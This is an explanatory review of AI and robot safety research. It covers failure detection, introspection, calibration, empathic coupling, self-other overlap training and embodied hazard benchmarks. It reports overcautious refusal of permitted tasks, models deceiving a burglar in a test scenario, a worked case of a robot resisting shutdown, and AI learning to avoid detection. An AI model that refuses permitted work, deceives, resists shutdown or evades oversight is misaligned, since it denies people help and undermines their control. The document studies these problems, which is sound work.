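Many newer robots run on a single vision-language-action model, with no written plan to check. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones, so they need a way to detect when they are failing.

*SAFE* also reports that these models carry useful information about their own failures. When a model was failing, its internal states tended to fall in the same region, even when the tasks were quite different. The model didn't necessarily act on this information. In some runs, the robot failed to grasp an object but still went on to the step of putting it down.

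The proposed detector is a small network that reads the internal states and produces a failure score. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from successful runs to limit false alarms. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the detector was useful but far from reliable. The better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

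Several papers try to improve on it. The detector in *Foresight* (2026) predicts what should happen next and raises an alarm when something else happens. In one run, the robot dropped the book it was carrying, and the alarm went off before the run ended. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that can detect many dangerous movements with another that can warn earlier, and the robot raises an alarm if either goes off. Conditions may change after developers set the threshold, so *SAFECAST* (2026) tests whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes helps.

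An agent that detects a failure still has to fix it. *CARE* (2026) notes that recovery has received relatively little attention, and that most robot benchmarks start each task from a fixed arrangement. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a robot system that monitors its work and tries to repair its mistakes. Before the first attempt, a vision-language model turns the instruction and the starting images into a condition for success. The model then monitors the robot, decides when to intervene and specifies a repair, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. After the repair, the model checks that the scene is ready for another attempt. If the robot can't recover by itself, a person takes over, and the robot learns from the demonstration.

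Liu and colleagues tested this on four tasks with 20 trials each. At first, the robots succeeded in 19 of the 80 trials (23.8%). After more training on their own successes and people's demonstrations, they succeeded in 62 (77.5%), and adding the repair skills raised this to 70 (87.5%). Most of the gain came from the extra training, though the monitor had helped collect the data for it. On one task, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of data collection, but in none of seven in the fourth.

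That is real progress, but "success" here means completing the task by the monitor's or the researchers' definition. The failure detectors likewise depend on how the task is defined. *SAFE* counts a run as failed if the robot doesn't accomplish its task. In *FailureSpot* (2026), annotators marked when a robot first clearly departed from its objective, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. A robot that smoothly poured 250 ml would probably pass all of these tests if its instructions said "a full cup".

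In a system like the one Liu and colleagues built, the monitor derives its condition for success from the instruction, so misreading the instruction could affect everything that follows. The robot would detect departures from the wrong goal and correct them. It asks for help when it gets stuck, which doesn't happen when it is competently doing the wrong thing. As people step in less often, they also have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

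### Can a language model monitor itself?

In these robots, a separate detector or a second model often does the checking. A language model with information about its own tendencies could in principle warn people before it acted. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have any such information that an outside observer lacks.

Researchers trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in imaginary situations, such as what the second letter of its next word would be. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it relied on more than the examples. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions tended to change to match. But this worked only on simple tasks, and models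 had little success predicting properties of their longer answers.

In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey at the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice direct changes to their internal states. He found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept inside a model, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best models noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when he had added nothing. In some cases, they reported the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so they couldn't have worked it out by reading their own words.

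Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a self-monitoring loop. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also added the concept of bread to its earlier internal states, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have compared its output with some trace of what it had been about to produce. This is a kind of comparator, and it had the same weakness as the robot with the cup, because it accepted the wrong result when someone changed the reference.

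### Knowing when it might be wrong

For most purposes, it matters more whether a model can tell when its answer is likely to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when these were suitably formatted. OpenAI reported the next year that GPT-4 was well calibrated before its final training but noticeably less so afterwards.

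The way people grade models could explain some of this overconfidence. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model then gains by guessing even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. They proposed telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some level t, and taking away t / (1 − t) points for each mistake. If p is the chance of being right, guessing earns on average

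p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should say that it doesn't know.

Models can also fail to learn from how they have just done. In a 2025 study, Trent Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots play a game like Pictionary and estimate their scores. One of Google's Gemini models identified about one of 20 sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14. Newer models may judge themselves much better, but the result shows that a model can finish a task and still greatly overestimate how well it did.

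KnowNo avoids this problem by comparing the model's past confidence with what people wanted and correcting for the difference, so it doesn't rely on the model's self-knowledge. A record that somebody else has checked can largely replace introspection for deciding when to ask for help.

### Models of one's own body and attention

In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) describe how infants develop a more basic kind of self-knowledge: where their limbs are, what is within reach and which events they have caused. They suggest that robots could develop similar abilities by exploring their own movements, and that this would help them work safely around people. A kitchen robot that picks up a bread knife can reach further and do more damage. If its model of its body doesn't include the knife, it may misjudge how far it needs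 to stay from people.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that a different self-model, the *attention schema*, helps the brain control its attention. The schema is a simplified description of what the brain is attending to. He also thinks people use the same ability to work out what others are attending to, which would make them better at cooperating.

In 2024, Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano tested this idea on small neural networks. They gave some networks a component that modelled the network's own attention. These networks became better at classifying what other networks were attending to, and their own attention became easier for others to classify. Pairs of these networks also did better at painting a scene together, which required them to predict each other. Just making a network more complex didn't produce the same improvement.

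In a related study that year, researchers including Graziano trained networks to predict their own internal states as well as do their main task. The networks became simpler by several measures, which the researchers suggest may make them easier for others to predict.

Both studies used small networks and simple tasks, and the painters cooperated because their training rewarded it. An attention schema wouldn't give a network a reason to help someone or information about how much water she wants. It would contribute to safety more indirectly. If the person can tell from the robot's behaviour that it is about to fill the cup to the top, she has a chance to stop it at 150 ml.

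## Would needs of its own make an agent care about people?

A robot can monitor its body and attention without caring whether anyone gets the right amount of water. Some neuroscientists think it would care if it both had needs of its own and shared people's feelings.

### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't say whose goals. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive. It does this through *homeostasis*, keeping internal quantities such as temperature and energy within the range it needs. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well homeostasis is going. Hunger, for instance, makes an animal look for food before it starves.

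Today's robots have no use for such signals because people keep them charged and repaired. Man and Damasio propose robots made of soft materials with built-in sensors, so that a cut in the robot's skin would be a real threat it could detect. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, an article in Science News, reports that they expect such a robot to find new ways of protecting itself, and think this could make it more generally intelligent.

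*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) describes Damasio's best-known evidence that feelings matter, a patient called Elliot who felt very little after a brain tumour and surgery. He could still reason, but he couldn't even choose a doctor's appointment, perhaps because no option mattered to him more than another. The case is decent evidence that people need feelings to make choices, but it doesn't show that machines do, since ordinary software can choose an appointment by comparing scores.

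A robot that protects itself might harm people in the process. To prevent this, Man and Damasio propose giving it two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They argue that an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically.

### Reading feelings and sharing them

*Cognitive empathy* is the ability to work out what someone else feels, and *affective empathy* is a change in one's own feelings in response to theirs. If hot coffee splashes on someone's hand, a kitchen robot with only cognitive empathy can tell that the person is in pain. In a robot with affective empathy, that pain would also move some internal quantity away from its target.

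Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising feelings and performing suitable responses. They think an AI limited to this would resemble a sociopath, who may read people well but isn't troubled by their pain. They conclude that to be safe, AI must itself be vulnerable. Damasio, a co-author, told Margaret Crable for *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

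The comparison has limits. Nerantzi points out that psychopaths are conscious people with impaired emotions, whereas there isn't enough evidence that AI can feel anything. What seems more important for safety is that a human psychopath is dangerous partly because he wants things for himself, such as money or status. A pocket calculator has no empathy either, but it wants nothing, so it has no motive to cheat anyone. An AI without needs could still pursue a harmful goal that somebody gave it, but giving it needs would add a selfish motive.

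Existing chatbots can also behave antisocially without having any needs. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that training language models on narrow sets of examples can produce behaviour that mirrors narcissism, psychopathy and similar human traits. Lulla told Crable that prompts alone easily brought out such traits, while strongly prosocial prompts made chatbots more neutral than empathetic.

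### One unit of food

Vulnerability is easier to assess with a definite reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the meeting of a bodily need. In this kind of model, an agent has a *drive*, D, which measures how far its body is from its target state. With a single need, a common choice is the squared distance between the current state s and the target s*:

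D = (s* − s)²

The reward at each step is the fall in D. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is less than 1, its total reward over an endless run is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can only do better by keeping later drives low. It can't gain by starving itself to enjoy a bigger meal, because it loses at least as much by getting hungrier as it gains by eating enough to return to its earlier state.

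Suppose an agent has one unit of food. It is 3 units short of its target, and its partner is 5 units short. The benefit of food is the drop in the squared deficit. Eating the food cuts the agent's deficit from 3 to 2, a benefit of 9 − 4 = 5. Giving it away cuts the partner's deficit from 5 to 4, a benefit to the partner of 25 − 16 = 9.

If the agent's reward depends only on its own body, giving the food away earns it no reward, so it eats the food itself, even if it knows its partner is hungrier. Once it's full, it may give away food it doesn't want, but it has no more reason to do that than to drop the food on the floor.

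Now suppose the agent's drive also includes its partner's, multiplied by a weight w. Giving the food away is then worth 9w, so the agent does it only if w is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56. The necessary weight depends on how hungry the agent is:

| Agent's own deficit | Value of eating | Weight above which it feeds a partner 5 units short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.56 |
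| 4 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.00 |

With w = 0.5, an agent 3 units short would eat the first unit of food and give the second to its partner.

### Sharing through a mesh

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether simulated agents would learn to share. They modelled their first environment on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes some to the other agent, the Partner, which can only wait. An agent with high energy that gets no food during a step has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy. An episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

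Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the Possessor, 20 times each.

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts (w = 0.5) | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shares often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Shares mainly when the Partner is low |

A weight of 0.5 would be slightly too low for the agent with the single unit of food, but it was enough here because sharing raised the Possessor's own drive less on average. The drive was about 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. Feeding a low-energy Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which counts as 1.47 for the Possessor. If the Possessor has high energy, missing a meal gives it only a 10% chance of a 2.94 increase in its own drive, or 0.29 on average. If it has low energy, it should eat first.

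The pattern was the same in two more realistic environments. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move. One agent with the affective version brought food to an immobile partner, which could then move again.

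These results support coupling much more than vulnerability. Yoshida and Man built the coupling into the reward rather than finding that it developed from the agent's needs. The cognitive version, which comes closest to the sociopath that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, was vulnerable because it needed food. It could see that its Partner needed food too, and it let the Partner starve. Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent with no needs of its own whose reward depended only on the Partner's. By the arithmetic above, that agent should share even more readily, because eating would earn it no reward.

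The Possessor's failure to share without coupling also depends partly on the reward. It received no reward just for staying alive, so it lost little when the Partner starved and the episode ended. If it had received a point for every step, it might well have learned to feed the Partner to keep the episode going. But such an agent would have a reason to stop sharing as soon as it no longer needed the Partner.

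### Learning to read a partner

In the first study, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's energy level, which a robot wouldn't have with a person. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to infer the Partner's.

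The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in the row of squares, with 95% confidence intervals. The cognitive and full versions received the energy level that the Possessor had inferred.

| Version | Learned to read expressions | Didn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its target energy and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessor seems to have given it almost no food, even after learning to read its expression. On average, the coupled versions kept the Partner alive much longer, even when they hadn't learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and say it needs further study.

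This is the best evidence that having its own needs could help an agent understand others, because the Possessor learned what hunger looks like from its own hunger. But the method worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way. A robot with a low battery doesn't look like a hungry person, so it would probably have to learn people's expressions from people.

Designers can sometimes build in a correspondence between a robot's body and a person's. *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* (2018) describes a robot that maps a person's shoulder movement onto its own arm. If the movement would cause the robot synthetic pain, it responds as though the person may be in pain. This could help in treating a shoulder injury, but most of what hurts people has no obvious equivalent in a robot's body.

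### Overlap without a body

A language model has no body to protect, but developers can train it to represent others more like it represents itself. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues took this idea from brain research. People's brain responses to their own distress and to someone else's overlap more than usual if they have performed extreme acts of altruism, while responses to their own pain and to someone else's overlap less in people with psychopathic traits.

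Their method gives a model pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, "you" intend to steal an object and have to recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it, and you have to recommend a room to him. Training then reduces the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, measured at one layer.

In the main test's scenario, the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with a cheap object.

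| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general ability test hardly changed for Mistral but fell from 8.81 to 8.40 for Gemma and from 8.96 to 8.50 for CalmeRys. In a treasure-hunt story not used in training, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time.

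Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent to lure a follower towards a fake goal. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

These are large effects, but they may have little to do with empathy. A model recommending a room to itself would name the one with the expensive object. Training it to process Bob's question the same way might just make it give Bob the same answer. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models generally confused themselves with Bob by asking where Bob thought an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma were always right, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. So the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, but they may have confused the two when recommending rooms.

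Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers, which might work just as well. It's also unclear which kind of overlap matters. In Gemma, the gap between self and other fell from 11 to 7.67 in one type of layer but stayed at 0.527 in another. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and they haven't yet tested the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

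A model can be honest without being concerned about people. Telling a burglar where the valuables are, for example, is honest but doesn't help the owner. Homeostatic coupling makes another agent's condition count towards the reward, whereas overlap training doesn't directly make anybody's welfare count. Overlap could also lead a model to assume that people are like it. For example, a robot that never gets cold might leave a window open in winter.

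### Protecting itself from people

Coupling might not outweigh a robot's reason to resist being switched off. Suppose switching it off would move its state from its target to 6 units away, a loss of 36, but would also solve a problem that keeps a person 5 units from her target, a gain of 25. The robot would accept this only if w, the weight it gives her needs relative to its own, exceeded 36/25, or 1.44, so even a robot that weighted both equally would resist.

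Engineers could raise the weight, or design the robot so that it needs to keep its motors from overheating but doesn't need to stay switched on. But the more threats they leave out, the less vulnerable the robot is, and vulnerability was supposed to make it care. Homeostasis does at least limit how much an agent wants, since an agent that has reached its target gains nothing from more food, although it might still hoard food for later.

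Man and Damasio reply that a robot with feelings wouldn't be dangerous if it also had empathy, which they describe partly as knowing about the feelings of others. Man's later simulations with Yoshida show that such knowledge isn't enough. Safety would then depend on an obligatory link between others' distress and the robot's own, but a robot can sometimes relieve its own distress without helping anyone.

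In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Students who felt mainly upset often left when leaving was easy. Students who felt concern for her usually offered to take her place. The coupled agents in the simulations couldn't look away, and only food could improve the Partner's expression. A more capable agent might avoid people in pain, or give them something that stopped them from showing it.

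Damasio has patented a version in which designers choose internal variables to represent an AI's "health". As Crable describes it, undesired actions would upset these variables and good ones would steady them. The AI's needs would guide it well only if the designers chose well. Crable also notes that threatening to shut down an AI could teach it to avoid detection. An AI that expected misconduct to damage its health might learn the same thing.

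### Whose distress counts?

According to *In praise of empathic AI*, people favour their own group and get tired of expressing empathy, while AI seems to express it more consistently and fairly. Engineers could also give everyone's needs the same fixed weight in the robot's drive, and fatigue would not reduce that weight.

Even with equal weights, the robot would be unfair to people it can't perceive or understand. It would give no weight to someone in pain in the next building, and might give none to someone whose face shows little emotion. If robots learned to infer others' states from their own experience, as Yoshida and Man's agents did, they would probably understand other robots best, and coupling could then make them kinder to each other than to us.

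A person's bodily needs can also differ from what she wants. Someone fasting before an operation is hungry, and a robot that shares her hunger has a reason to bring her food, but it shouldn't. It has to respond to her decision to fast as well as her discomfort, and the coupling in these simulations covers only energy.

### Could it suffer?

Dietrich and colleagues worried that a machine with a human psychology could suffer, and a vulnerable machine with real feelings could suffer too. *Artificial consciousness* (2023) describes a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 because of this risk. It also mentions a more hopeful view, that a conscious system could avoid much suffering through states like those Buddhist meditators describe.

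There is no good reason to think that Yoshida and Man's agents suffered, since each had only a single energy level and a small network that learned which actions raised its reward. But Christov-Moore and colleagues face a difficulty whether or not a machine can feel its low energy. If it can't, a coupled machine still doesn't feel anyone's pain, and Christov-Moore and colleagues could object that its empathy is only a performance. If it can, the machine's own welfare matters, and making it vulnerable exposes it to harm.

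A machine's behaviour matters more for people's safety than its feelings. The simulated agents shared food reliably once their partner's needs counted in the reward, whether or not they felt anything. Some users may also prefer a machine without feelings. In the survey reported in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses (8.3%) favoured a robot that understands people's physical and mental states but has no feelings of its own.

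## Do systems that understand a situation act safely in it?

Many factory robots avoid hitting people without understanding anything about them. In a common method called *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors such as laser scanners track how close the nearest person is, and the robot slows or stops before the gap gets too small. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the smallest safe gap in ISO/TS 15066, its guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. ISO added this guidance to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

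The formula adds up how far the person and the robot could move towards each other before the robot has stopped:

minimum distance = H × (R + S) + V × R + B + allowances

H is the person's speed and V is the robot's. R is the time the system takes to react, S is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is how far it travels while stopping. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions, and how far someone can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects them.

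Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers must assume if they don't measure it. The robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react, and needs another 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 s, and the robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake. The minimum distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m, plus the allowances.

The scanner may react to a trolley just as it does to a person. The system has sensory grounding, because it measures a real distance, and it has a self-monitoring loop with a reference value, but it has no concept of a person or an injury. So an agent can avoid collisions without shared concepts, although its engineers needed them to decide what counts as harm and turn it into a number.

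Some newer robots use a general AI model for the same job. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest model for robot planning halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that stopping when someone comes too close is a key requirement in collaborative safety standards.

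Such a model can tell a person from a trolley, but it may be slow. At the speeds above, each extra tenth of a second before the robot reacts adds 0.26 m to the minimum distance. In Hansen and Xu's tests, the model's estimate of exactly when an event happened in a video was off by 0.96 s on average. Those tests weren't about noticing people, but a delay that long would add about 2.5 m, which is more than many kitchens have room for. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

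### What a safe distance doesn't cover

A robot can follow the ISO guidance and still bring someone the wrong medicine. Suppose a woman asks the kitchen robot for her blood-pressure tablets and it brings her husband's sleeping pills instead. The robot could put the box on the table and back away without ever coming within 0.89 m of her. If it hands her the box directly, it has to come closer, so the guidance's second method applies, which limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body.

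In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that existing standards cover only harm that happens on impact, so they miss cases such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Stopping can also be unsafe. A robot steadying someone on the stairs could hurt her by freezing when a second person walks past.

To prevent harm of this kind, a robot has to consider what things are and what people will do with them. If it hands someone a cup of descaler, there are at least three possible explanations. It may not understand that descaler is dangerous to drink. It may understand this but not know that the cup contains descaler. Or it may know both and hand over the cup anyway because its training rewarded it for doing as it was told. Better concepts would prevent only the misunderstanding. A sensor or a label could supply the missing information, but neither would help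 if the cause is the robot's training.

### Questions about danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test for misunderstanding. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people's safety judgements about 90% of the time, compared with 49% for random answers.

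In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well on ASIMOV's safety questions as its robotics version, even though the robotics version had been trained on questions of that type. A model can apparently learn a lot about what hurts people without robotics training.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made a harder version. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model predicts the most likely injury and how severe it would be. It then predicts whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged, and how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

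A robot has to identify dangers and predict what its actions will change. The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, but they were worse at predicting the results of actions. The best scores were 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the injury afterwards.

The models were also less accurate with videos than with written scenarios. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell much less. This may be because whoever writes a scenario has already picked out what matters. The text mentions the pill, whereas a video also shows the carpet, the curtains and the toys. But the videos showed different scenarios from the written ones, and about two-thirds of the videos contained no realistic injury, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perception.

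The last part of the benchmark gives the model a robot's physical limits, for example that each arm can carry 10 kg, then shows it a picture and asks it to point to objects the robot can handle. Even the best model broke the limits in 38.6% of cases, and the worst in 75%. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and checked each one against the limit before answering. It broke the limits less often than any other model. Its training was brief, so it probably already had most of the concepts it needed but hadn't been applying them to each object in turn.

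These results are from September 2025, and Google reports that its 2026 robotics model is much better at staying within physical limits and noticing people. Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, puts more emphasis on action. According to Parada, it tests whether a model refuses to issue unsafe commands, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

### From recognising a hazard to avoiding it

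An agent can answer questions about danger correctly and still act dangerously when it isn't being questioned. SafeAgentBench, which researchers in China introduced in 2024, gives simulated household agents a mix of hazardous and ordinary instructions. In a later version of the study, the most cautious agent rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Most tasks were short, with about three steps and four objects.

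In 2025, Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked several language models whether a robot should carry out various tasks, and found similar problems. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone. The models overwhelmingly accepted taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids have compared losing them to having a leg broken.

This looks like a failure of shared concepts, since a robot that is tidying up may treat a cane as just another object on the floor, like a newspaper. But missing concepts probably don't explain why several models also accepted a task in which a robot would intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, because they very likely knew what a knife was. The models only gave written answers and were older than today's, so the study shows how a robot's planner can fail but not how often current robots would do such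 things.

In an ordinary home, the instruction is usually harmless and the danger appears while the agent is carrying it out. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household tasks with 388 such risks. In one, an agent has to put an apple on a plate, but only finds out that the plate is dirty when it opens the cabinet. It has to wipe the plate *before* putting the apple on it. If the agent wiped the plate afterwards, a test based only on the final scene would not detect the mistake.

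Every agent completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. One of the stronger open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, finished 66.5% of the tasks but only 27.3% of all tasks safely. When Lu and colleagues told it to list the hazards before planning, it dealt with 67.9% of the hazards it encountered, up from 42.0%. But it finished only 49.1% of the tasks, so the share it finished safely rose only to 29.8%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was noticing the risks.

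### When the agent can see everything

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noticing risks is the whole problem by giving an agent a perfect description of the room. It replaced the camera with a complete written list of the objects and their properties, which might specify that a metal spoon was inside the microwave.

The models first judged single actions, then planned whole tasks, such as microwaving a slice of potato, in kitchens with an average of 12 potential hazards. Farag and colleagues ran the planning test several times, at first without giving the models any safety advice. In the version with the most help, the models received examples of safe plans and written guidelines, then checked their own plans for hazards.

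Some drop in performance is to be expected, because a plan has to avoid every hazard. If a model recognised 97.4% of hazards, as GPT-5 mini did, and had to avoid 12 in a row, its chance of success would be 0.974¹², or 73%. The third column of the table gives this estimate for four models. The estimate is rough, because hazards aren't independent and a plan may not run into some of them.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Estimated chance of avoiding 12 hazards | Plans without hazards, no safety advice | Plans without hazards, most help |
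|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 91% | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 73% | 30% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 64% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 36% | 28% | 51% |

With the most help, the first three models came fairly close to the estimate, so small errors that add up may explain much of the remaining gap between recognising hazards and avoiding them. Without help, they did far worse than the estimate, so there must be another reason for the gap in that case.

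Perhaps the models didn't check for hazards unless something prompted them to. In the test of single actions, Farag and colleagues reminded the models about safety and asked directly whether each action was safe. A person who knows that a stove should be off can also forget to turn it off. Such a failure doesn't fit neatly under misunderstanding, missing information or motivation, because the agent has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

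Missing information probably contributed too. The benchmark counts a cabinet door left open as a hazard, and a model without the guidelines had no access to that rule.

A plan can also avoid every hazard by achieving very little. Without advice, the small model Qwen3-4B produced hazard-free plans as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but it completed only 30% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 93%. Gemini with the most help completed 78% of tasks safely, the highest rate. Even with help, GPT-5 mini and Claude triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards on average.

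### The newest models

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,632 decisions. Some came with a single picture and others with a series of frames from a task in progress. A model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. For a task in progress, it could also try to recover from a failure or call a person.

Cui and colleagues scored each decision in three stages. The model had to choose the right kind of response, give the right reason, and then propose something that would work. It could pass a stage only if it had passed the earlier ones.

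| Model and test | Right response | Right reason too | Workable action too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single picture | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single picture | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, task in progress | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, task in progress | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two best models on single pictures, both sometimes understood the danger but handled it badly. In tasks in progress that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate action in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response for the right reason. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 20.2%.

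Both models lost more points by choosing the wrong kind of response. Many of those mistakes were overcautious. With single pictures, Claude Opus 5.5 held back on 49.2% of the tasks it could safely have gone ahead with, but went ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that called for refusal, a question or precautions. It never went ahead with a harmful request. An overcautious kitchen robot is annoying and might do harm by refusing to fetch medicine, but SafeAgentBench found very different failures.

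Training can also make a model's excessive caution worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. Its complete score on tasks in progress rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it no longer went ahead when it should have held back. But it also held back on 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 47.4%.

### Does grounding itself prevent harm?

Cui and colleagues also ran some of the models without pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete score fell from 50.3% to 32.3% on decisions with a single picture, and from 57.4% to 22.2% on tasks in progress. Putting the earlier frames in the wrong order lowered the score on tasks in progress from 57.4% to 44.4%, so the model had been using the order of events as well as what was in view.

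This is the closest thing to an experiment that varies grounding alone, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. But removing the pictures also removed all information about the scene, some of which a person could have restored in words, as Farag and colleagues did with their written lists. The model clearly needed information about what was in front of the robot, but the test doesn't show that this information had to come from pictures. The pictures also came from AI-generated videos, and the scores measure the model's stated decisions, not a robot's actions.

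No published study seems to vary only an agent's sensory grounding and then measure how much harm the agent causes. A fair test would give two copies of the same robot the same facts about a room, one through its camera and the other through a person's description, and count the spills, breakages and injuries each one causes. For now, the claim that grounding makes agents safer rests mostly on tests of what they perceive, know and plan.

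### Risks that a body adds

A body also gives a system new ways to do damage. If a chatbot confuses descaler with tea, it produces a wrong sentence that someone may notice, but a robot that makes the same mistake may pour the descaler into a cup. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how a hazardous instruction can pass from a robot's high-level planning into its motors.

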